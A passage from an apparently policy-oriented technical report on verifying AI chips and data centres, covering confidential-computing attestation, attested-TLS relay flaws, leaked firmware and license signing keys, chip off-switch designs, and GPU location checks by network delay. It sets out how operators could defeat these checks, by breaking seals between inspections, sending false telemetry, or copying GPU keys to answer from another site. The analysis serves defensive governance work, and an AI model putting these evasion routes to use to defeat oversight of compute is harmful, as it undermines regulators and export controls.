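Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). The operator records the permanent identifiers of its processors when it acquires them, then signs a statement about a second identifier that each machine generates at first boot. A factory reset replaces this second identifier, so an operator that resets a machine before selling it does not leave the buyer a valid endorsement. Sakurai notes that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that links a machine's reports to the provider, but does not appear to offer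 it to other organizations.

Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, lets any organization sign certificates for Intel, AMD or Arm CPUs. Checking a certificate added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines, far less than a TPM quote takes. The Arm tests used an emulator. Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, points out that the check still works if someone steals an attestation key, because the key remains tied to the chip it came from.

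| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Does it check the host's software? |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The facility operator | Yes, on bare-metal servers |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | No |
| AMD's provider key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | No |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | No |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Several organizations, by majority vote | Not at its current level |

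The column on host software matters because some attacks extract secrets from a CVM through a modified hypervisor, without touching the hardware. A machine under such an attack would still pass a check against a list, as long as the operator owned it. DCEA can detect the modified hypervisor, but it needs more cooperation from the cloud provider.

"Proof of Cloud" is also the name of an alliance that keeps a shared registry of CPUs and their physical locations. Members visit a site to see the hardware in person, and adding a machine takes a majority vote, so the registry doesn't depend on one operator's claims. According to the Ritual author, only this first level was operating when the post appeared. The alliance also planned a level that uses DCEA and another that monitors machines continuously. The author thought that visiting every CPU would not scale, and noted that the public still could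 not search the registry.

Every list describes the machines as they were when someone compiled it. Flashbots warns that a stolen server restarted without a factory reset keeps its valid POE identity until the endorsement expires or the operator revokes it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add in *Mind the Gap* that an operator could knowingly let an endorsed machine leave the building, and its reports would still pass. The smuggler in the CNAS account exploited the same weakness by moving his chips after the inspection.

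### Tying evidence to a connection

Evidence from the right machine is of little use if the verifier's connection ends at a different one. TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the server presents a certificate and the two sides agree on temporary keys. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence so a client can confirm that its connection ends inside an approved CVM. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-authors found that common versions don't reliably establish which CVM that is.

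Some versions are open to diversion, in which the client reaches the wrong server running the right software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard called TLS-a. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client checks the software but not the server's identity. Sardar's slides on RA-TLS (2025) list diversion within a data center and to a different one. A regulator could therefore believe it had checked a declared site when it was connected to another.

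Relay is harder to prevent. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. None of the seven prevented relay.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the problem to timing. The server produces its evidence before there is a key to encrypt the application's data, so the evidence can't refer to that key. As a result, the client can send its data to the wrong machine even if the hardware and its signatures are sound.

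CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The platform bound its attestation evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection itself. It in effect assumed that nobody outside the confidential virtual machine could obtain the key, and an attacker who did could relay the session.

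Researchers disagree about how hard it is to obtain that key. Sakurai argues that, if the CVM's software is sound, the key can leak only through a physical attack, so proof that a trustworthy organization holds the machine would also protect against relay. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the attack works without physical access. They point out that a CVM with poor random numbers might generate a predictable key, and cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signaling success. They concede that this doesn't show a break in any particular attested TLS system.

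The dispute may matter less for governance than it seems, because an owner with full privileges inside its own CVM could read the key unless the regulator required software that hid the key from administrators.

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* names three other systems that had the same weakness: Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. In July 2026 the consortium's code was archived, and one affected draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Their document is a working draft that also gives preliminary scores for further flaws still under review.

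They compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for other attacks on confidential computing, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. The comparison can't include TEE.fail, which has no score because Intel and AMD put physical attacks out of scope.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the evidence can refer to the connection's keys. Van Lare suggests attesting each CVM before any connection exists and giving a shared secret only to those that pass. He works for Anjuna, which sells a product based on this approach. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes leaving TLS unchanged and having the client hold back its data until attestation of that connection succeeds.

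### When the operator is the suspect

DCEA and the operators' lists rely on the same circular argument. The verifier trusts the chip's evidence because the building keeps attackers away from the chip, and trusts the building because its operator would lose too much by cheating. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" whose reputation and future revenue are worth more than anything it could gain from a physical attack.

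The argument can be written as a simple condition. If cheating would bring the operator a gain G, the chance of discovery is p and discovery would cost L, cheating pays only when

G > p × L

Suppose a cloud provider could make $1 million from one customer's data, would lose $10 billion in business if customers found out, and has a 1 percent chance of being caught. The expected loss is $100 million, so the provider has no reason to cheat. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital or a bank can reasonably accept this argument. The customer also has a contract and can sue.

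When a regulator is checking the operator itself, a secret training run might be worth $500 million to the operator, and the fine might be $2 billion. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $200 million, less than the gain. The operator can also lower that chance, because it controls the building and much of the evidence. Under a treaty, the government may have ordered the cheating, and can then protect the operator from punishment and forbid staff to talk. A rival state would have little reason to rely on the operator's commercial reputation.

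DCEA's two roots of trust don't solve this problem. They are independent if an intruder controls only the host's software, but an operator with physical access can attack the CPU, as TEE.fail shows, and may also be able to tamper with a TPM outside the CPU package. An operator that issues the TPM certificates doesn't need to attack the TPM, because it can certify one in any location. A single dishonest operator could therefore defeat both roots.

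A regulator could avoid this circularity by having someone other than the operator vouch for the machine. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify hardware outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. They compare this to Apple's controls on its Private Cloud Compute servers, though Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Apple's approach doesn't let third parties verify the hardware independently.

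To apply this to AI servers, an inspector might visit the site and watch the operator reset the machine's attestation identity, in case someone had extracted the old keys. The inspector would then request a report, record the CPU and GPU identifiers, and seal the server so that nobody could reach the memory or the chips without leaving a trace. The inspector would then sign a certificate for that combination of parts. TEE Anchor's format could carry the CPU's identifier, but it would need an extension for the GPUs.

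The seal is necessary because an operator could easily carry out a 15-minute attack between any two visits. It doesn't stop the attack, and nobody learns of a broken seal until an inspector checks it. If inspectors come every 90 days and an operator breaks a seal at a random time, the regulator learns of it 45 days later on average. The operator could sign false reports throughout that period and keep signing them elsewhere until the regulator revokes the certificate. Sensors that report an opening immediately would shorten the delay if the operator can't block or imitate their messages. Network-delay measurements could help show between visits whether a chip has moved, but not whether someone has opened its server.

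Seals take work to maintain because servers need repairs. If 3 percent of a data center's 10,000 servers need opening each year, technicians will break 300 seals for legitimate reasons, nearly one a day. Each repair needs a witness and a new seal, and a new certificate if technicians replace a chip. If the operator's staff do this alone, the regulator must again trust the operator.

Choosing an inspector is difficult between rival states. A dishonest inspector could use the same physical attack as a cheating operator to extract keys from a server and read the data on it, so neither side should be alone with an open machine. The Proof of Cloud alliance's registry shows how several organizations can share the task, but its majority vote would let some members overrule a state that distrusts them. A treaty body could instead require signatures from both sides, or from a third party that both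 have vetted. Either side could then block the certification of an honest data center by refusing to sign, so the treaty would also need a way to settle such refusals.

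## Stolen, leaked and test signing keys

A seal on a server can show that somebody opened it, but it can't protect the private signing keys that a chip maker or a licensing authority keeps elsewhere. Secure boot, attestation and licensing all depend on such keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check shows only that someone used the private key, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes.

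### Five kinds of key

The damage from a lost key depends on what it signs and how many devices accept it.

| Key | What a thief could do | Devices affected | Can the owner replace it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver signing | Pass off malicious software as the vendor's driver | Any computer whose operating system accepts the vendor's signature | Yes, if the operating system's block list reaches the computer |
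| Firmware signing | Install altered firmware that passes secure boot | Every device that checks firmware against that key | Often not, because many devices hold the public key or its hash in fuses |
| Vendor's certificate authority | Certify fake devices as genuine | Every device the authority certified, since fakes would look the same | In part: verifiers can reject the old authority, but genuine devices then need new certificates |
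| One device's attestation key | Sign false reports in that device's name | One, if the key is unique | Not if it is fused, though some CPUs can generate a new one |
| License issuing | Issue unlimited licenses | Every chip that accepts that key | Not if the public key is part of the circuit |

An owner can generate a new key pair in moments, but devices already sold may still accept signatures made with the old key.

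Losing one machine's attestation key usually does the least damage, because a verifier can reject further reports from that machine. Losing some other keys inside chips can affect more machines. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a researcher extracted the Global Wrapping Key, a root key, from an Intel Gemini Lake processor in March 2026. The key is stored in hardware fuses, so no patch can replace it.

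### Thefts and leaks

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have copied a terabyte of data. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the company confirmed losing employee passwords and some proprietary information, but did not confirm the amount. The group released two of Nvidia's certificates for signing drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* gives their expiry dates as 2014 and 2018.

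Criminals signed malware with the stolen Nvidia certificates even though the certificates had expired. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) warned that expiry did little to reduce the danger. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explained that Windows would still install a driver signed with them. It was therefore wrong to assume that an expired key is harmless. The malware authors got the keys for free, though nobody has published what the break-in cost the original attackers.

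Drivers run on the host computer, and the GPU's own firmware has separate signatures. The stolen data reportedly included firmware and hardware schematics, but a copy of the firmware doesn't let anyone sign a new version. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly reported the theft of a firmware-signing key for an AI accelerator. A careful thief would keep such a theft secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

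Ordinary computers have a much worse record. Intel's Boot Guard checks the first firmware a PC or server runs. The manufacturer fuses a hash of its public key into the chipset. The matching private key signs a file that identifies a second key, and the second key signs a description of the approved firmware. Anyone with both private keys can sign altered firmware that Boot Guard will accept.

*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of these keys. In one of them, someone posted six gigabytes of firmware material publicly on GitHub in 2022. It included five Boot Guard private keys and one for another component, which together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. It is still unclear whether this was a mistake or an attack.

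In April 2023 a ransomware group attacked the computer maker MSI and later released 1.5 terabytes of its data. Matrosov and Pagani count four leaked Boot Guard keys, which affect 116 MSI devices, and 27 leaked keys for signing firmware images, which affect 57 products. An earlier analysis, Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), found that the Boot Guard keys affected 166 products. Binarly also examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it.

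According to Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, Intel stressed that system manufacturers, not Intel, generate the Boot Guard keys. But researchers had found the same keys in products from different manufacturers, which should be impossible if each generates its own. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) reports that Intel later acknowledged that some production systems used example keys from its reference code. A break-in at one manufacturer could therefore expose a key that a competitor also uses.

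In the third leak, Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for other brands, itself included two Boot Guard private keys in a software update package. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on the keys. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, says in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) that Clevo reportedly withdrew the package but announced no further remedy.

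### Test keys in finished products

UEFI Secure Boot, the usual form of secure boot on PCs and many servers, has a master key called the Platform Key. Its holder can change the lists of approved and forbidden software. The firmware supplier AMI gave manufacturers test versions of this key and expected them to replace these with their own. Many never did, although the test certificates were labeled "DO NOT TRUST".

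Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* showed in July 2024 that more than 10 percent of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used an untrusted key. The list of affected products had almost 900 entries, and the firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024. A suspected employee of a contract manufacturer had posted one of the private keys on GitHub behind a four-character password, so an attacker could obtain the master key for the devices that used it with little effort.

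Binarly then let anyone upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of the 10,095 uploaded images (7.8 percent) contained an untrusted key. The affected images came from PCs, enterprise servers, medical devices and voting machines. The sample isn't random, because people who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload, but the rate is close to the one in Binarly's own collection.

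The outcome was better than for Boot Guard because software can change a Platform Key. CERT/CC links to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key on devices people already own. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year. They were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in 2025 firmware, since a manufacturer can't easily change a key's hash once it is in the fuses.

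AI servers may have the same weakness in their baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* describes several Supermicro servers whose BMC root of trust depends on a key labeled as a test key. Supermicro replied that the private key had not leaked and was as well protected as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key had not leaked but doubt that it was as well protected, and they found it still in use in the latest firmware. If the private key leaked, anyone with administrator access to the BMC, including the server's owner, could install their own firmware.

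### Two failures in October 2026

The most recent cases involve authorities that vouch for others by issuing digital certificates. The Indian company eMudhra created eight intermediate certificates with private keys that anyone could guess, because each key had only 256 possible values. Two of the eight certificates were for signing software. As Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* explains, operating systems, browsers, routers and many other products keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so each product needed an update. Everyone had assumed that a certificate authority would generate its keys at random.

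Attackers obtained the key that Keystone, a maker of hardware wallets (small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency), uses to confirm that a wallet is genuine. BTC-Echo's *Nächster Hardware-Wallet-Hersteller gehackt* (2026) reports that they got in through a flaw in a monitoring tool on the company's website. With the key, they could make fake wallets that pass as real ones. Protos' *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* says new wallets will use a new key and the company will destroy its unshipped stock, which BTC-Echo puts at 18,835 devices. Keystone still vouches for wallets delivered before the attack, but not for later ones.

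A GPU maker whose certificate authority's key was stolen would face a similar choice with far more expensive products. A regulator with a list of serial numbers and device keys from before the theft could continue to accept the GPUs on it. Without such a list, the regulator couldn't tell a report signed by a genuine GPU from one signed by an imitation.

### A signature check that failed without a theft

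A slide deck from the security conference LABScon (2025) lists leaked keys and verification bugs as separate ways to defeat Secure Boot. CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in AMD's CPUs, is a verification bug. It affected microcode, the low-level code that determines how a CPU carries out its instructions. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed.

Google's researchers found that AMD's check on updates used an insecure hash function, which let them produce updates that passed without AMD's private key. Matrosov and Pagani trace the flaw to AMD's use of an example key printed in a NIST publication, which makes this another case of a sample key ending up in a finished product.

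Solar Designer (2025), in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduces Google's advisory on a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode signatures. The attack requires administrator control of the host, outside any virtual machine, and could defeat AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines. The demonstration made the CPU's random-number instruction always return 4 but also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would have ignored it. Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw in February 2025. Google had tested four generations of AMD's Zen processors, and AMD added the fifth to its bulletin in April 2025.

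A faulty check is usually easier to fix than a leaked key. AMD could correct its check with new microcode, and on processors that support SEV-SNP, a tenant can confirm from the attestation report that the machine has the fix. Correcting Boot Guard's code would not help a laptop whose fuses still make it trust a leaked key.

The repair works only on machines that receive it. Kollenda notes in *The Angry Path to Zen* that researchers can still load custom microcode on unpatched systems. An owner under investigation could keep some servers unpatched to do the same. A regulator that requires an up-to-date report would reject those servers, but only if it knew they existed.

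### One license key for 10,000 security blocks

A license-issuing key could determine whether AI chips run at all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed the design that Ansari reviews, in which a chip contains thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to a licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that nonce, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops its part of the chip.

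The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows for up to 40,000 per block. At that upper figure, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

To see how much the redundancy helps against physical tampering, suppose an attacker had to disable all 10,000 blocks, and could disable each one without harming the circuits around it 999 times out of 1,000. If the attempts were independent, the chance of ending up with a working chip would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. The success rate is invented, and the attempts might not be independent.

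A stolen license key removes this advantage. Petrie's design hardwires the authority's public key, or possibly several keys, into the chip. The main design doesn't give different blocks on a chip different authorities, and Petrie suggests dividing authorities only between batches of chips, so every block in a batch would accept the thief's licenses. The thief would have to sign 10,000 nonces for each chip, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Petrie acknowledges that theft of the authorizing keys would bypass the off-switch completely.

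If the public key is hardwired into a chip, nobody can later substitute a false one, and because the key isn't secret, an attacker gains nothing by extracting it. But no update can remove a compromised key from a chip already sold.

Petrie suggests adding blocks of other designs in case someone breaks the main cryptographic method. Some would share a secret key with the authority. Others would use no cryptography. Each of these would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a monthly license would have to supply 50 that the block picked at random. After about five years, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so in each request. That would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. Blocks of both kinds could also limit the damage from a stolen signing key, but only if a different organization held their secrets, because a single break-in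 could expose everything the authority kept in one place.

Ansari compares this design with a single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure, while the scattered blocks are redundant but have no shared enclosure. That comparison concerns physical attacks. If the single processor accepted instructions signed with one licensing key, someone who stole the key could control it as easily as the scattered blocks.

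### Vaults, shared signing and separate keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the private key. IBM's 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened the case or drilled through it, according to Unmitigated Risk. An HSM would probably have kept MSI's private keys out of the stolen archive. But Binarly notes that most tools for creating Boot Guard keys are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file, so a manufacturer would have to change its tools as well as buy the hardware. An HSM also can't detect whether a message is malicious, so an intruder who controls the computer that sends signing requests can get valid signatures without seeing the key.

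Threshold signing makes key theft harder by dividing the power to sign among *n* parties, so that any *k* of them can sign together but a smaller group can't. Petrie recommends such an arrangement. It also has to guard against losing the license key, since chips would stop permanently if somebody destroyed every copy. Suppose that each party has a 5 percent chance of losing its share to a thief and, separately, a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign.

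| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the authority can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which may not be true if all five use the same model of HSM. Rival states would also have to decide who can block a license. If every license needed both governments' signatures, either government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

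Threshold signing suits firmware better than licenses. A vendor releases firmware rarely enough for people in several organizations to examine each version before signing it. Petrie's estimate of 36 trillion licenses over five years is about 230,000 a second. Computers would have to approve them automatically, so an intruder might get licenses by sending false requests to enough of those computers. One signature could perhaps cover many nonces, but the blocks would need extra circuitry to check it.

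Separate keys for each generation or batch limit the damage from a theft. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. A company with few keys can guard them more easily, but has to update more devices if one is stolen or leaked. Using separate hardwired keys also raises manufacturing costs, because each new key requires changing at least one of the masks that print the chip's circuits.

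Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would still unlock 50,000 of them. The authority would need more than 100 batches to keep that number below 10,000. It would also need to store the keys separately, or a thief could take them all at once.

### Public logs of signed firmware

A public log is a permanent record of everything a vendor signs. Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute software in one, and its customers' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match the log. Web browsers use a similar system for certificates. After eMudhra's failure, Google could report that the log held no certificates signed by the six affected web authorities. Recent browsers reject unlogged certificates, so anyone misusing those keys would have had to log their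 certificates publicly or give up most web users as targets.

A firmware log would work the same way only if something rejected unlogged firmware. A thief has no reason to publish an altered version, and a chip that checks only the signature will run it. A remote verifier could catch the altered firmware by comparing the chip's measurements with the log, but this depends on which part of the chip takes the measurements. If permanent boot code measures the firmware before running it, the report will contain a hash that isn't in the log, even though the signature is valid. If the signed firmware measures itself, the thief can make it report whatever hash the verifier expects.

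Logs cost less than new hardware, but a vendor has to publish every build, including test versions, and someone has to check the entries. A log of hashes shows that everyone received the same firmware, but not that the firmware is safe.

### Revocation on devices that stay offline

Revocation means telling others to stop trusting a key. It works best when the verifier checks whether a key has been revoked. If a regulator learns that someone has extracted a GPU's attestation key, it can immediately reject that GPU's reports, and the owner can't prevent this by disconnecting the GPU.

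Stolen firmware and license keys are harder to revoke because the device itself checks the signature, so it has to receive the revocation, verify it and store it permanently. Even cooperative companies find this difficult. Secure Boot keeps a list of forbidden software, and Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the UEFI Forum's website lacked entries that Microsoft's had. Manufacturers who used the Forum's copy left their customers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

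An owner can keep using a stolen key by preventing the revocation from reaching the chip. A chip that never connects to a network will accept the revoked key indefinitely. An expiry date on the key may not help, because an offline chip often gets the time from its host, which the owner controls.

Petrie's licenses avoid part of this problem because they expire automatically. But an owner who has the license key can issue new ones inside the building without contacting anyone.

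Rollback protection deals with a related weakness, in which an owner reinstalls genuine old firmware with a known flaw. A common method uses a version counter made of fuses, which the chip can advance but never reset. Each firmware version carries a number, and the chip rejects firmware numbered below its counter. Without this protection, a patch may achieve little. Binarly found that a Supermicro BMC running the latest firmware would still accept an older version.

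The counter also has drawbacks. A chip has a limited number of fuses, and the operator can't undo a faulty update by returning to the previous version. Writing to fuses may also need a high voltage from elsewhere on the chip. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable this supply in blocks that use similar one-time memory to count licenses. Version counters could have the same weakness.

An offline chip's counter doesn't advance, so the chip still accepts every firmware version it accepted when the owner disconnected it. Even on an updated chip, the counter doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can give altered firmware a higher version number and sign it.

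A regulator could refuse to count a chip as compliant unless it regularly proves that it has the latest version, and send inspectors when the reports stop. The owner could still use the chip but would lose the benefit of a valid report. If the manufacturer hardwired the lost key into the circuit, regaining control of the chips means replacing them.

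## Nvidia's fleet attestation and the checking of chip location

If a regulator wants every licensed chip to report regularly, Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence service could do part of the work of collecting the reports. The service, which became generally available in May 2026, monitors data-center GPUs and checks signed evidence from the newer ones. Nvidia's documentation presents it as a tool for monitoring GPU health and predicting failures. In November 2026, as Congress examined the company's export compliance, Nvidia gave it the second purpose of showing US officials where exported GPUs are.

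### What the service collects

The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent streams readings, known as telemetry, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator can see GPUs in many data centers on one dashboard. The main readings are power, temperature, performance and hardware errors (NVIDIA, 2026). The service also checks that drivers, firmware and startup settings are consistent, because one misconfigured driver can slow a large job.

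Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent only reads data, and it supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Cryptographic attestation is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can also sign a report about its firmware, but the service doesn't appear to use this, so its data on Hopper GPUs comes entirely from software on the host.

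A read-only agent can't switch a GPU off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switches. A GPU that the service locates in a forbidden country will therefore keep working. Enforcement then depends on what people do with the information, such as investigating the buyer or refusing to sell it more chips.

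### Signed evidence and unsigned readings

The GPU reports described earlier cover firmware and settings, but not temperature or power draw. Fleet Intelligence therefore combines evidence that an operator can't alter with temperature and power readings that the operator can alter.

| Output | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identity, firmware and configuration (Blackwell and Vera Rubin) | A report with the GPU's signature | Withhold the report, but not change it |
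| Power, temperature, performance and errors | The agent on the host | Send false values |
| Server startup settings | The agent on the host | Send false values |
| Size of the fleet | A count of enrolled GPUs | Leave GPUs out |
| Location | Network delay, by a method Nvidia hasn't fully explained | Uncertain, because it depends on whether the GPU signs the timed reply |

Outsiders can read the agent's open code to see what an unmodified copy does, but an operator with full control of the server can run a modified copy or give the original false readings. To detect this, a verifier would need evidence about the host's software as well as the GPU. The GPU signs its own report, so a modified agent can't alter it without detection, but Nvidia still supplies the reference values against which the report is checked.

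An operator that uses the service to find overheating GPUs has no reason to falsify temperature readings, but one that has secretly sold some of its GPUs might keep sending plausible readings for them. With Hopper GPUs, the service would have no signed evidence to contradict those readings.

### Measuring distance by network delay

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says smuggling usually goes through a shell company or distributor in a third country. The chips arrive there legally, then smugglers relabel them and ship them to China.

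Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and that an attacker can fake them. The main alternative uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends a GPU a nonce and starts a timer. The GPU signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and stops the timer.

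Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance *d*. If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time for the round trip, then

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request traveled at most about 1,000 km of cable each way. The straight-line distance is usually shorter because cables bend. A cautious verifier might use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of a radio signal through air, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur rules out Shenzhen at either speed.

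An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Relaying defeats many other checks but not this one, because forwarding the nonce to a GPU in another country adds travel time. Innocent causes such as congestion and indirect cable routes also add time, so a landmark should repeat the test and keep the shortest result. A slow reply fails to show that the GPU is close, but it doesn't show that the GPU has moved.

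The method works best when the forbidden country is far away. A landmark 150 km from the border would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is on the other side. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking, describes it as verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. A landmark at the center of that circle would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds to confirm this.

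Signing takes time too. Rezabek and colleagues found that CPU reports on Google Cloud took about 50 milliseconds each. If a GPU took as long, the delay would add 5,000 km to the distance limit. Subtracting a typical signing time would be risky, because an attacker with faster hardware could use the difference to answer from farther away. A designer could have the GPU certify a temporary key in advance and use that key for quick replies. But if the host's software held the key, the test would locate that software or a copy of the key, not necessarily the GPU.

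Estimates of the cost of verifying chip location vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts a software-only scheme at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, gives 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The estimate of less than $1 million makes sense only if the scheme has far fewer landmarks or uses existing servers. A demonstration with H100s used existing servers in Google's cloud.

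Nvidia has described its method only in outline. In December 2025, a company official said the software would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. TecnoAndroid notes that the November 2026 announcement didn't explain how audits would verify location. Outsiders therefore can't tell how tight Nvidia's distance limits are, or whether the GPU signs each timed reply.

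### What a timely reply leaves unproved

A timely reply proves that someone with the GPU's key was within the distance limit at that moment. The verifier has to assume that nobody has copied the key to conclude that the GPU itself was there. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. Another device could then use the copied key to answer from the approved site while the GPU worked elsewhere. TEE.fail extracted keys cheaply from a CPU, but that doesn't show what the same attack on a GPU would cost.

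Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests can't show that the method would work in a national scheme, which would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of GPUs, including some whose owners were trying to pass them off as missing ones.

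One GPU's reply also gives no information about the other 71 in its rack. Either every GPU must answer separately, or the verifier needs evidence that they are still together. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one engineer describes neighboring systems that regularly contact one another, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. A timed reply from one member could then show where the group is, which the contacts alone don't. This combination would still depend on the neighbors' keys and on software that the owner couldn't alter.

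A GPU's location doesn't show who is using it either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Both uses would pass the same location check. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies could remotely access the equivalent of almost a million H100s in Southeast Asia. That is about as much computing power as he attributed to Chinese-designed chips inside China, though he stressed that such access is hard to measure.

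### The Commerce Department's rules on remote access

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to address this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

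The rule can require a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of computing power. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data center or to linked ones that share resources or workloads.

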